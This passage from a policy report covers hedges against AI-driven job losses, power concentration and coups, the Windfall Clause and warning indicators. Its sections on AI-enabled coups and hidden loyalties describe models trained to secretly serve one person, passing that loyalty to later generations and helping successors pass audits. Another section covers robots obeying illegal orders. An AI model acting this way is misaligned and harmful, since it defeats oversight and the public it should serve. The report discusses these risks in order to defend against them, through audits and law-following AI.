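At the second tier, Anthropic would also support regulation and incentives to slow the pace at which companies replace workers. It wants these to apply equally to all companies, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. For the third tier, it lists possible policies, including a universal basic income and taxes on AI use, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

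The top threshold is vague. US unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, the highest monthly figure since the current series began in 1948, but it reached about 25% in the Great Depression. In today's workforce, the difference is about 17 million people. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income, since relying on the unemployment rate alone may mean acting too late, but it sets no thresholds for them.

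A more serious weakness is that the tiers are ordered by the severity of the disruption, not by how long each measure takes to introduce. New taxes appear in the last tier but probably take longest to introduce. A government that waited until unemployment passed its historical peak before drafting them would have to borrow heavily in the meantime, perhaps when its deficit was already large. Anthropic recognises this problem for capital accounts, which is why it puts them in the first tier. Legislators should use the tiers to decide when to start payments, and pass most of the necessary laws much earlier.

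OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, includes a public wealth fund, a tax system that relies more on capital, and "adaptive safety nets". For the safety nets, governments would first make existing programmes work properly, then define packages of cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes set thresholds.

OpenAI's summary of the idea doesn't name the measure of disruption or the level that would count. Those are the hardest parts of a trigger to agree on, and without them the proposal doesn't commit anyone to act. Because the thresholds concern disruption caused by AI, officials would also have to prove that AI was the cause, as they would with displacement insurance. The Senate ladder avoids this problem by using total unemployment. OpenAI does call the ideas early and exploratory. Its *Industrial policy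 for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports more than 400 responses and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop the ideas.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in these proposals, because they sell the technology that may displace workers, and government support for those workers makes rapid adoption easier for voters to accept. OpenAI also asks governments to ensure affordable access to AI for everyone, which would bring it customers. Anthropic says it will pay its fair share but doesn't say how much that is. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, and a company that recommends taxes on its own products is partly arguing against its interest. But they are a reason to check whether the companies support specific bills that would cost them money.

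Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into brakes that slow automation, steers that influence employers' and workers' choices, buffers that reduce hardship, and shifts in the role of work or the ownership of wealth. Most measures in this section are buffers. They replace income but create few jobs, and Brookings says training doesn't directly create good jobs either. Its suggestions include recruiting many more people into nursing and the building trades. Employers in those fields already lack staff, so this would be useful whether or not AI causes mass unemployment.

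### Bills so far

GovAI counted six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly address AI's effects on work. They mostly concern data and training. GovAI doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits could expand fast enough if job losses came quickly. It recommends strengthening unemployment insurance and designing policies that can grow with the disruption.

Later proposals are more ambitious. In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to tax the AI industry to pay for an AI Horizon Fund. Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) say it would finance training and a stronger safety net. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) describes a plan to fund temporary jobs for the 2 million Americans who have been out of work longest.

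In October, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats expanded the 2025 benefits bill. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) describes the additions as "transition wages" for people who retrain after AI displaces them and a separate tax on data centres to help pay for worker assistance. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. The longest extensions would therefore already be in effect when unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic's second tier.

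The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would give states until January 2028 to meet many of the new standards for regular benefits, so some workers could wait more than a year for its protection even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow. The 2025 version went to the Senate Finance Committee and never became law. All of these autumn proposals come from Democrats.

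State legislatures have done more to limit the replacement of workers by AI than to help workers who lose their jobs. Brookings reports that Illinois forbids replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI, and that New York lawmakers have proposed taxing or denying subsidies to companies that replace workers. In New Jersey, several bills would create a right to retraining.

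Some countries already have much of the necessary protection in permanent law. Denmark lets employers hire and fire fairly easily, but also provides generous unemployment benefits and active help in finding work. Such a system can respond to a temporary shock without a new AI law, although a lasting fall in employment would strain its finances too.

### Tying income more tightly to work

A critic who expects the fall in demand for labour to last can object that many of these hedges would strengthen the link between work and income when society needed to loosen it. Wage insurance pays only people who take another job. Tax credits for keeping staff reward companies for preserving jobs that may no longer make sense, and unemployment benefits usually depend on past earnings and a continuing job search. Anthropic concedes that some of its early measures could make matters worse in this way, and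 expects to phase them out.

Temporary arrangements sometimes last. American employers began offering health insurance widely during the Second World War, partly to get around wage controls, and many people still lose their cover when they lose their jobs. People who benefit from a new programme or run it may resist replacing it. But Congress cut Trade Adjustment Assistance sharply and then let it lapse, so legislators can end a programme for displaced workers.

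Preparing only for permanent mass unemployment would be a far more expensive mistake if the shock turned out to be temporary. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US output. Some recipients would pay part of it back in taxes, but the program would still be too expensive to count as a hedge.

Governments can design these policies to reduce the conflict. A good payment system can deliver a basic income as easily as unemployment benefits, and capital accounts pay out whether or not their owners work. Wage insurance and retention credits can carry an expiry date, so that they end unless legislators renew them. Anthropic suggests that unemployment benefits start as a share of past wages and move towards a common minimum as unemployment lasts longer. The accountant would receive most of her old pay at first, while a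 quick return to work was likely, and later the same basic amount as everyone else. Legislators would also have to relax the job-search rules as vacancies disappeared, or people would still have to look for jobs that no longer existed to receive the minimum.

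## Hedges against concentration of power

Taxes on AI companies could replace the revenue governments lose when wages fall, but a government that relies on them depends less on its citizens. Rulers funded by oil tend to be less accountable than those who need their citizens to prosper and pay taxes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect. They also describe how AI could let a ruler do without soldiers, officials and workers.

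### How a few people could take control

Even dictators rely on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the attorney general resigned instead. An AI system trained to put the president's instructions first would have carried out the order.

An army could lose this protection without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, generals facing a dangerous rival hurry to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Automating part of the army would be enough, because a coup can succeed with very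 few troops if the others don't intervene. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all ten will obey about once in a thousand attempts. If obedient machines replace eight of them, the chance of success rises to one in four. Real commanders watch each other, so a plotter who makes success look inevitable may have to win over only a few. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, a plotter who controlled it could tell them all simultaneously that the coup had already succeeded.

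The head of an AI company could also train models that secretly serve him while appearing to serve their buyers. When humans develop the models, this takes a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice. Once AI systems do most of the development, he could order them to insert the hidden loyalty, and each generation of models could pass it on to the next. An army might eventually buy a model with this loyalty. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, although Davidson and colleagues described this deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

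Leaders could also keep the strongest systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers, if the systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Whoever commanded them might break into many military systems at once or design weapons in secret. A head of state could use them more quietly, to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution, and prosecute opponents under laws that the government has never had the staff to enforce fully.

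Economic dominance can turn into political power too. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that if AI does most of the work, most income goes to the owners of capital, and nobody else can catch up by working harder. A small lead could also grow. In their toy model, growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²). If one economy is a single time step ahead of another, the ratio between them is

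e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1).

The leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2. If growth were at a constant rate, the ratio would never change. A company with such a lead could buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, and influence regulation to protect its position. If the government then tried to break up the company, the company might have enough factories and robots to resist by force.

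All these routes require AI that can replace people in important institutions or outperform experts in fields such as hacking and weapons design. The evidence for them is mostly reasoning from how past coups worked, and coups have been rare in mature democracies. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw a substantial chance of more large economies turning authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. Cheap protection can therefore be worth having even for a government that doesn't expect robot armies.

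### AI that refuses illegal orders

If automation removes people who might refuse an illegal order, AI systems could be trained to refuse it instead. A government could buy only from developers who train their systems to obey the law even when a senior official tells them to break it, an approach known as law-following AI. For military systems, Davidson and colleagues add that no individual should control enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could need approval from several senior officers, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The government can write these conditions into contracts it would sign anyway, so they cost little to adopt.

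Deciding what counts as illegal is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about the law. A plotter can feed an AI system false information, and the system has less context than a soldier who can see who is being arrested. The plotter could also use another AI to find a legal argument that the system would accept but human officers would dismiss as absurd. Some dangerous acts, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal, so the contract would have to forbid them separately.

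A weapon that refuses too many orders is useless in a war, so commanders would have a good reason to remove the safeguard. A sensible contract would probably require the weapon to refuse in flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest the supreme court, and to send doubtful orders to several human officials.

Outsiders can judge such rules only if they can read them. Some companies already publish a description of how their models should behave, often called a model specification. Publication costs almost nothing, and it would show whether a developer had put one person's orders above the law. But a company can publish good rules and train a model that doesn't follow them, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to report how well their models comply. They also want developers to show the full rules for military systems to several independent bodies, even if the public sees only a redacted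 version.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty would behave well in ordinary tests, so auditors have to look for the loyalty itself. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams that could examine its training data succeeded. An audit is therefore much less useful if the company withholds its data and code.

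Even a thorough audit might fail if the company's technology is far ahead of the auditors'. An audit could also come too late if the company's internal models have had a hidden loyalty for several generations, because those models may help prepare the model that the army is testing and work hard to help it pass.

Companies can make it harder to insert hidden loyalties into a model. One team can write the rules for the model, another can prepare the training data, and a third can train the model, so that no one person controls the whole process. Several people can review the code. Staff can also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, which would reveal any later change. These precautions slow research, and the records they create could become evidence against the company in court. The precautions must also apply to the chief executive, who can overrule the security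 staff at most companies.

### Sharing control and access

An army that buys AI from several companies is less exposed to a hidden loyalty in any one model. This protection disappears if all the suppliers use the same leading model to write their software, because that model becomes a single point of failure. Officials therefore need to check which models the army's suppliers depend on.

Courts and legislatures need access to strong AI systems too. A president with a million AI lawyers could issue orders faster than judges could read them. Davidson and colleagues would give political and strategic tools to the public where possible, or at least to every major party, but restrict hacking and weapons tools to a few trusted bodies that monitor one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available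 to the public. Giving officials, judges and legislators access to such models is close to a no-regret measure, because they would work better even if nobody ever tried to seize power. But each new user of a dangerous tool could steal or misuse it.

Sharing access to the best AI systems can conflict with hedges against other unlikely but severe outcomes. Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI projects into one, partly to protect the models from theft and end a reckless race. But a single project would have no rival able to audit it, and its leaders would have the best systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues would avoid such a project unless other dangers made it necessary. If the government created one, they would want legislators and courts to oversee it and several companies to sell access to its models.

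A determined leader could remove many of these protections, as Davidson and colleagues admit. But they argue that some removals would need the consent of people who stand to lose from them, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The second point is a good reason to adopt even imperfect measures, though it gives little reason to expect them to stop a leader who has already decided to stay in power.

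### The Windfall Clause

Another hedge is for AI companies to sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes. The paper suggests a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output, which is now a little over $1 trillion. The donations could support people who have lost their jobs to AI, or benefit humanity more broadly.

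A shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), also called *The Windfall Clause*, sets out a possible scale of rates. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

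For a company in the third bracket, with profits P in a world with output W, the formula is

donation = 1% × (0.01W − 0.001W) + 20% × (P − 0.01W).

If a company earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, it would owe $24 billion from the second bracket and $464 billion from the third, or $488 billion in all. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that level and would then owe the same sum every year forever. Using a discount rate of 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their stated assumptions seem to give about $1 billion instead, but either sum is small for a company with a real chance of earning trillions.

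This low expected cost also helps make the promise legal in the United States, where courts judge a company's decision by what its directors could expect at the time. In 2005, Facebook's board gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, so the grant would have been absurd if anyone had known what the options would be worth.

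Companies are more likely to sign while the profits are still hypothetical. OODA Loop's *Frontier AI Lab Dynamics* reports that OpenAI was expected to burn through $14 billion in 2026. Once a company is earning a windfall, its shareholders will have a strong reason to refuse.

Companies would also have a reason to break a promise to share windfall profits. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, compares the choices a company would have just before the windfall arrives. It could accept the certain cost of paying, or break the contract and risk a lawsuit. A judge who finds trillion-dollar profits far-fetched may award little or nothing in damages. The company could also sell its technology to a buyer that never signed, and the court would not force it to cancel the sale. Better drafting would help, for example by letting a panel of experts assess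 the damages or by promising shares instead of cash, but the analysis finds no foolproof solution.

Another critique, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause could concentrate power further, because control over so much donated money would give executives even more reason to race for AI supremacy. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company would normally receive 10% of its profits. If the company donates half its profits, he receives 5% for himself but may also decide who gets the other 50%. Readers replied that the original proposal would pay the money to a trust outside the company's control. The critic answered that no company seemed to have set up such a trust, and that managers would have great influence over its design. Naming the beneficiaries in advance would remove most of the problem.

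The clause could also miss the profits. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that competition will leave most of the gains with hardware suppliers and businesses that use the models, rather than with the AI companies. A tax could reach all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority. The money can also go to people abroad, whom a national tax or public wealth fund would probably leave out.

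A more basic limit of the clause as a hedge against concentrated power is that it would not change who controls the technology. The donations would relieve poverty and perhaps some public anger, but a company that gave away $488 billion of a $5 trillion profit would keep $4.5 trillion before tax, along with its models and data centres.

### Why triggers fail against power grabs

A trigger works only if someone is willing to act on it. Officials who monitor a river usually want to prevent a flood, but when the danger is that a president or an intelligence chief will seize power, the person who has to act may be the person the trigger is meant to stop. He can delay the report, dismiss whoever wrote it, or invoke the trigger against a rival who poses no threat.

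If the hypothetical $1,000 billion disaster is a power grab and the plotter controls the response, he never acts on a real alarm. The programme then averts nothing, but the government still spends an average of $4.9 billion on false alarms. Even without a plotter in charge, the preparation is not worth its $1 billion price if officials ignore more than about 18% of real alarms.

Opposition to a power grab also weakens as the danger grows. Each month may bring fewer soldiers who could refuse orders and fewer officials who could leak a document. By the time the evidence is clear enough to convince everyone, they may be unable to do anything about it. This differs from a slow flood, where people become more willing to pay for defences as the water rises.

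Binding limits therefore have to come before any sign of danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that agreement is easier then because, while nobody knows who will control the most powerful AI, almost everyone is better off ruling out a takeover. Two rivals might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

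Triggers usually impose restrictions, but legislators can also impose a restriction from the start and use a trigger to lift it. A law that restricts automated police units once abuse appears depends on someone recognising the abuse and acting. If the law instead forbids the units until the legislature approves them, the ban stays in force by default, and a leader who wants the units has to persuade others to allow them.

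### Emergency powers as a source of danger

The power to shut down a data centre might be essential against a rogue AI system, but a president could also use it against an opposition party's computers or a company that had refused him a favour. In the invented example, preparation would lose its entire net value of $1.3 billion if the powers it involves raised the chance of an equally damaging power grab by 0.13 percentage points.

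Emergencies also weaken the scrutiny that would otherwise catch a flawed system. Davidson and colleagues warn that governments may rush to deploy AI during a war or pandemic, with little oversight. In one of their scenarios, a head of state secretly launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and uses the emergency to dissolve the legislature.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) is a real but much milder case. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the appeal court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use"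 language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and it refused. On 3 March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the government more often applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies with suspected ties to hostile states. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that in August a federal judge in California found that the government could point to no credible threat and was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her order left the military free to choose another supplier but blocked the wider campaign, which included telling military contractors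 not to do unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude from its own systems.

Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the ruling to mean that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The Pentagon's argument is serious, because the elected government is accountable for defending the country, not a company. But the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, automated force and mass surveillance, are also among the most useful to someone seizing power. Letting the executive decide both what counts as a security risk and which company to exclude is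 a problem even if the Pentagon has no such plan.

The 2018 law is a procurement power and doesn't depend on a declared emergency. But officials can invoke it quickly on their own judgement about security, which is also what makes emergency powers dangerous. The dispute also shows a weakness in using contract terms as a hedge. Davidson and colleagues had counted on a government being unable to rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. The department could not make Anthropic sign, but it could exclude the company and buy from a competitor with fewer restrictions. Limits set in law would bind every supplier.

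### Expiry dates and votes

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and its value depends on who can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act, a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended one concerning Iran every year since 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency on the Mexican border. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators.

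If emergency powers over AI lapsed after two weeks unless both chambers of Congress voted to extend them, the president would need a majority in each chamber to keep them. Requiring a vote before the powers are first used would be too slow against a rogue AI system, because hours may matter. Two weeks is short, but Congress can act that quickly, as it did when it passed the Covid-19 relief law.

Legislative consent offers less protection when the president's party controls the legislature and fears him. A sunset clause doesn't protect against actions whose effects outlast the emergency. In two weeks, a government could replace election officials with AI systems loyal to the president, or copy a seized model. Both safeguards therefore suit temporary measures, such as disconnecting a data centre. The law should also list actions that remain forbidden during an emergency, including any change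 to who runs elections or commands automated forces.

### Who would restrain the companies?

Some people fear the opposite danger, that a constrained state could not stop a company from taking over. Davidson and colleagues note that complex competition cases often take years and that American law permits a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. A company whose AI made years of progress in a few months could become too powerful to challenge before the first hearing. Companies can also exercise power by limiting how the military uses their AI. Voters can remove a president over his surveillance policy but not a chief executive, and the next chief executive might choose restrictions that serve only the company.

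This is a good argument against limits that make the state ignorant or slow, but a weaker one against limits on who may give orders inside the state. A government can require three signatures before automated troops move and still test models, inspect data centres and break up monopolies. Davidson and colleagues want restraints on both governments and companies. They propose that governments oversee leading AI companies closely, forbid private weapons development without substantial public oversight, and write contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous projects.

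People can still disagree about whether abuse by the executive branch or a corporate takeover is the more urgent danger. Governments already have armies, police and prisons, so executive abuse requires fewer new capabilities. That could change if one company acquired most of the world's computing power or began to build robots in large numbers. Legislators could reasonably prioritize limits on the executive branch, but they should pass the duties on companies at the same time, while the state can still enforce them.

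## Which signs to watch, and how much each tells

A ban on automated police units protects people even if nobody sees a power grab coming, but most costly actions depend on someone noticing a sign that they are needed. Governments could watch hundreds of such signs, including test scores, payroll records and the amount of computing power each company controls.

A useful signpost is much more likely to appear if the severe outcome is coming than if it isn't. In the invented $1,000 billion disaster, the signpost is eight times as likely to appear if the disaster is coming, so seeing it raises the probability from 2% to 14%. If it were only twice as likely, the probability would rise to about 4%, and even a prepared government should ignore it. The signpost has to be at least 5.4 times as likely to raise the probability to 10%, where the emergency programme breaks even.

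Many impressive AI results fail this test. A minister learns little about future unemployment from a model that passes a law exam, because models would probably pass such exams even if lawyers were going to keep their jobs.

A signpost also has to appear early enough for the response to work. The number of people who have used up their unemployment benefits is a reliable sign of a jobs crisis, but many of them will already have missed rent or mortgage payments. Companies and officials shouldn't be able to change a signpost easily without changing the danger it measures. Someone also has to publish it often. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Few signposts have all these qualities, because early signs are usually ambiguous.

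### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

One way to find informative signposts is to ask forecasters what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewees then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their answer. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a branch for each possible result and a revised probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

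The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how their own probability of extinction would change if it happened or didn't. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their probability of extinction.

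Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 2%. One event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will rise to 11%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 1%. On average, finding out whether it happens moves her estimate by 1.8 percentage points. Another event would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, so the average movement is about 0.1 points. The first event is therefore far more useful to watch, even though the second would be more shocking.

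McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher on value of information than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The table gives some of the highest scores in each group, as a percentage of the maximum possible value.

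| Question | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems shut many citizens out of voting, banking, work or travel? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Does an effort to align superhuman AI succeed? | Websites | 0.28% |
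| Does AI pass a well-known version of the Turing test? | Websites | 0.27% |

Even the best question scored only about 6%, so a government shouldn't expect any single sign to settle the matter. The score also measures how informative an answer is without accounting for how much time it leaves to act. The top question was about large-scale deaths, which would change many forecasts, but a government that waited for them would be responding to a disaster that had already begun.

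The experts and the superforecasters also seemed to want different evidence. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical, gave most weight to concrete harms. The experts cared more than the superforecasters did about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned their systems with human aims. A government advised by both groups may therefore need to track both kinds of evidence to convince all its advisers.

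The exact scores deserve little weight because they come from eight forecasters making quick judgements about a remote event. Nobody can check before 2030 whether the forecasters change their minds as they predicted. The ranking also may not hold for job losses, because the ultimate question was about extinction. Still, a labour ministry could easily copy the procedure by asking its own advisers which figures, published within the next two years, would most change their estimate of mass unemployment.

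### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In METR's standard method, the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

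chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, that chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink any plan based on slow progress once AI can complete several-week software projects without help. If that means three 40-hour weeks, or 120 hours, the trend would get there in about eight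 months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if those estimates were consistently wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short.

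Estimates also become less precise as models approach the limit of a test. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than those of older ones, lowering some by up to 20%. An official could not have used such figures to determine whether a model had passed 20 hours.

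A doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast progress on short tasks may have looked more dramatic than it was, but that can't explain the recent growth at much longer task lengths.

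The larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to other work. Companies can train models intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in those two fields. METR has also begun testing judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

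In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the way he converted one measure of ability into another, or from workplace tasks that are impossible for anyone. But those problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

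Time horizons are therefore better evidence about some outcomes than others. Hacking resembles the tasks METR uses, because an attack on a computer either succeeds or fails, so a long time horizon is a fairly direct warning of large-scale misuse. It is weaker evidence that AI could do a manager's job, where much of the work is judgement and nobody can quickly check the result.

Another problem with ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, is that models soon reach the top score. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, close to the human experts' 90%. Since then many leading models have scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguishes between them. A government that tied a trigger to such a test would have an indicator that worked for three years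 and then barely changed, however quickly AI improved.

### How much AI research AI does

If AI systems do most of the research that produces better AI, progress could speed up sharply. Sarma and colleagues call this automation of research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. Their sample trigger for revising plans that assume slow progress is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

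Deciding what to count is difficult. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 on its own agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A 50% trigger would already have fired if it were based on the first figure, would be close to firing on the second, and would be far from firing on the third. None of these figures measures AI's share of all research, which would also depend on how much each kind of task matters.

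Automation may also fail to speed up progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies might need more and more automated research just to keep improving at the present rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but forecasts a smaller increase in the overall pace of progress because research has many other bottlenecks.

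METR tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. This is a better signpost than lines of code because it measures how quickly models improve, but the range is wide enough to include both a modest increase and a dramatic one.

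Governments will probably learn more from the trend over several quarters than from any single figure. If AI does a growing share of the work but models improve no faster, other bottlenecks are holding progress back. If AI's share and the pace of improvement rise together, and keep rising at several companies, officials have good reason to prepare for the shorter forecasts.

### The first signs in the labour market

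The best evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American companies that use the payroll firm ADP. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

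The gap on the same measure was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people, without dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly responded. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where they use it mainly to assist workers.

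Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they allow for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and their sample overrepresents large companies and exposed jobs. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

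French data show a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, from October 2026, finds that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Employers have also ended fewer contracts, and companies that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links the fall to jobs that people can do from home, which are easier to automate. In the American data, the gap remains after allowing for remote work.

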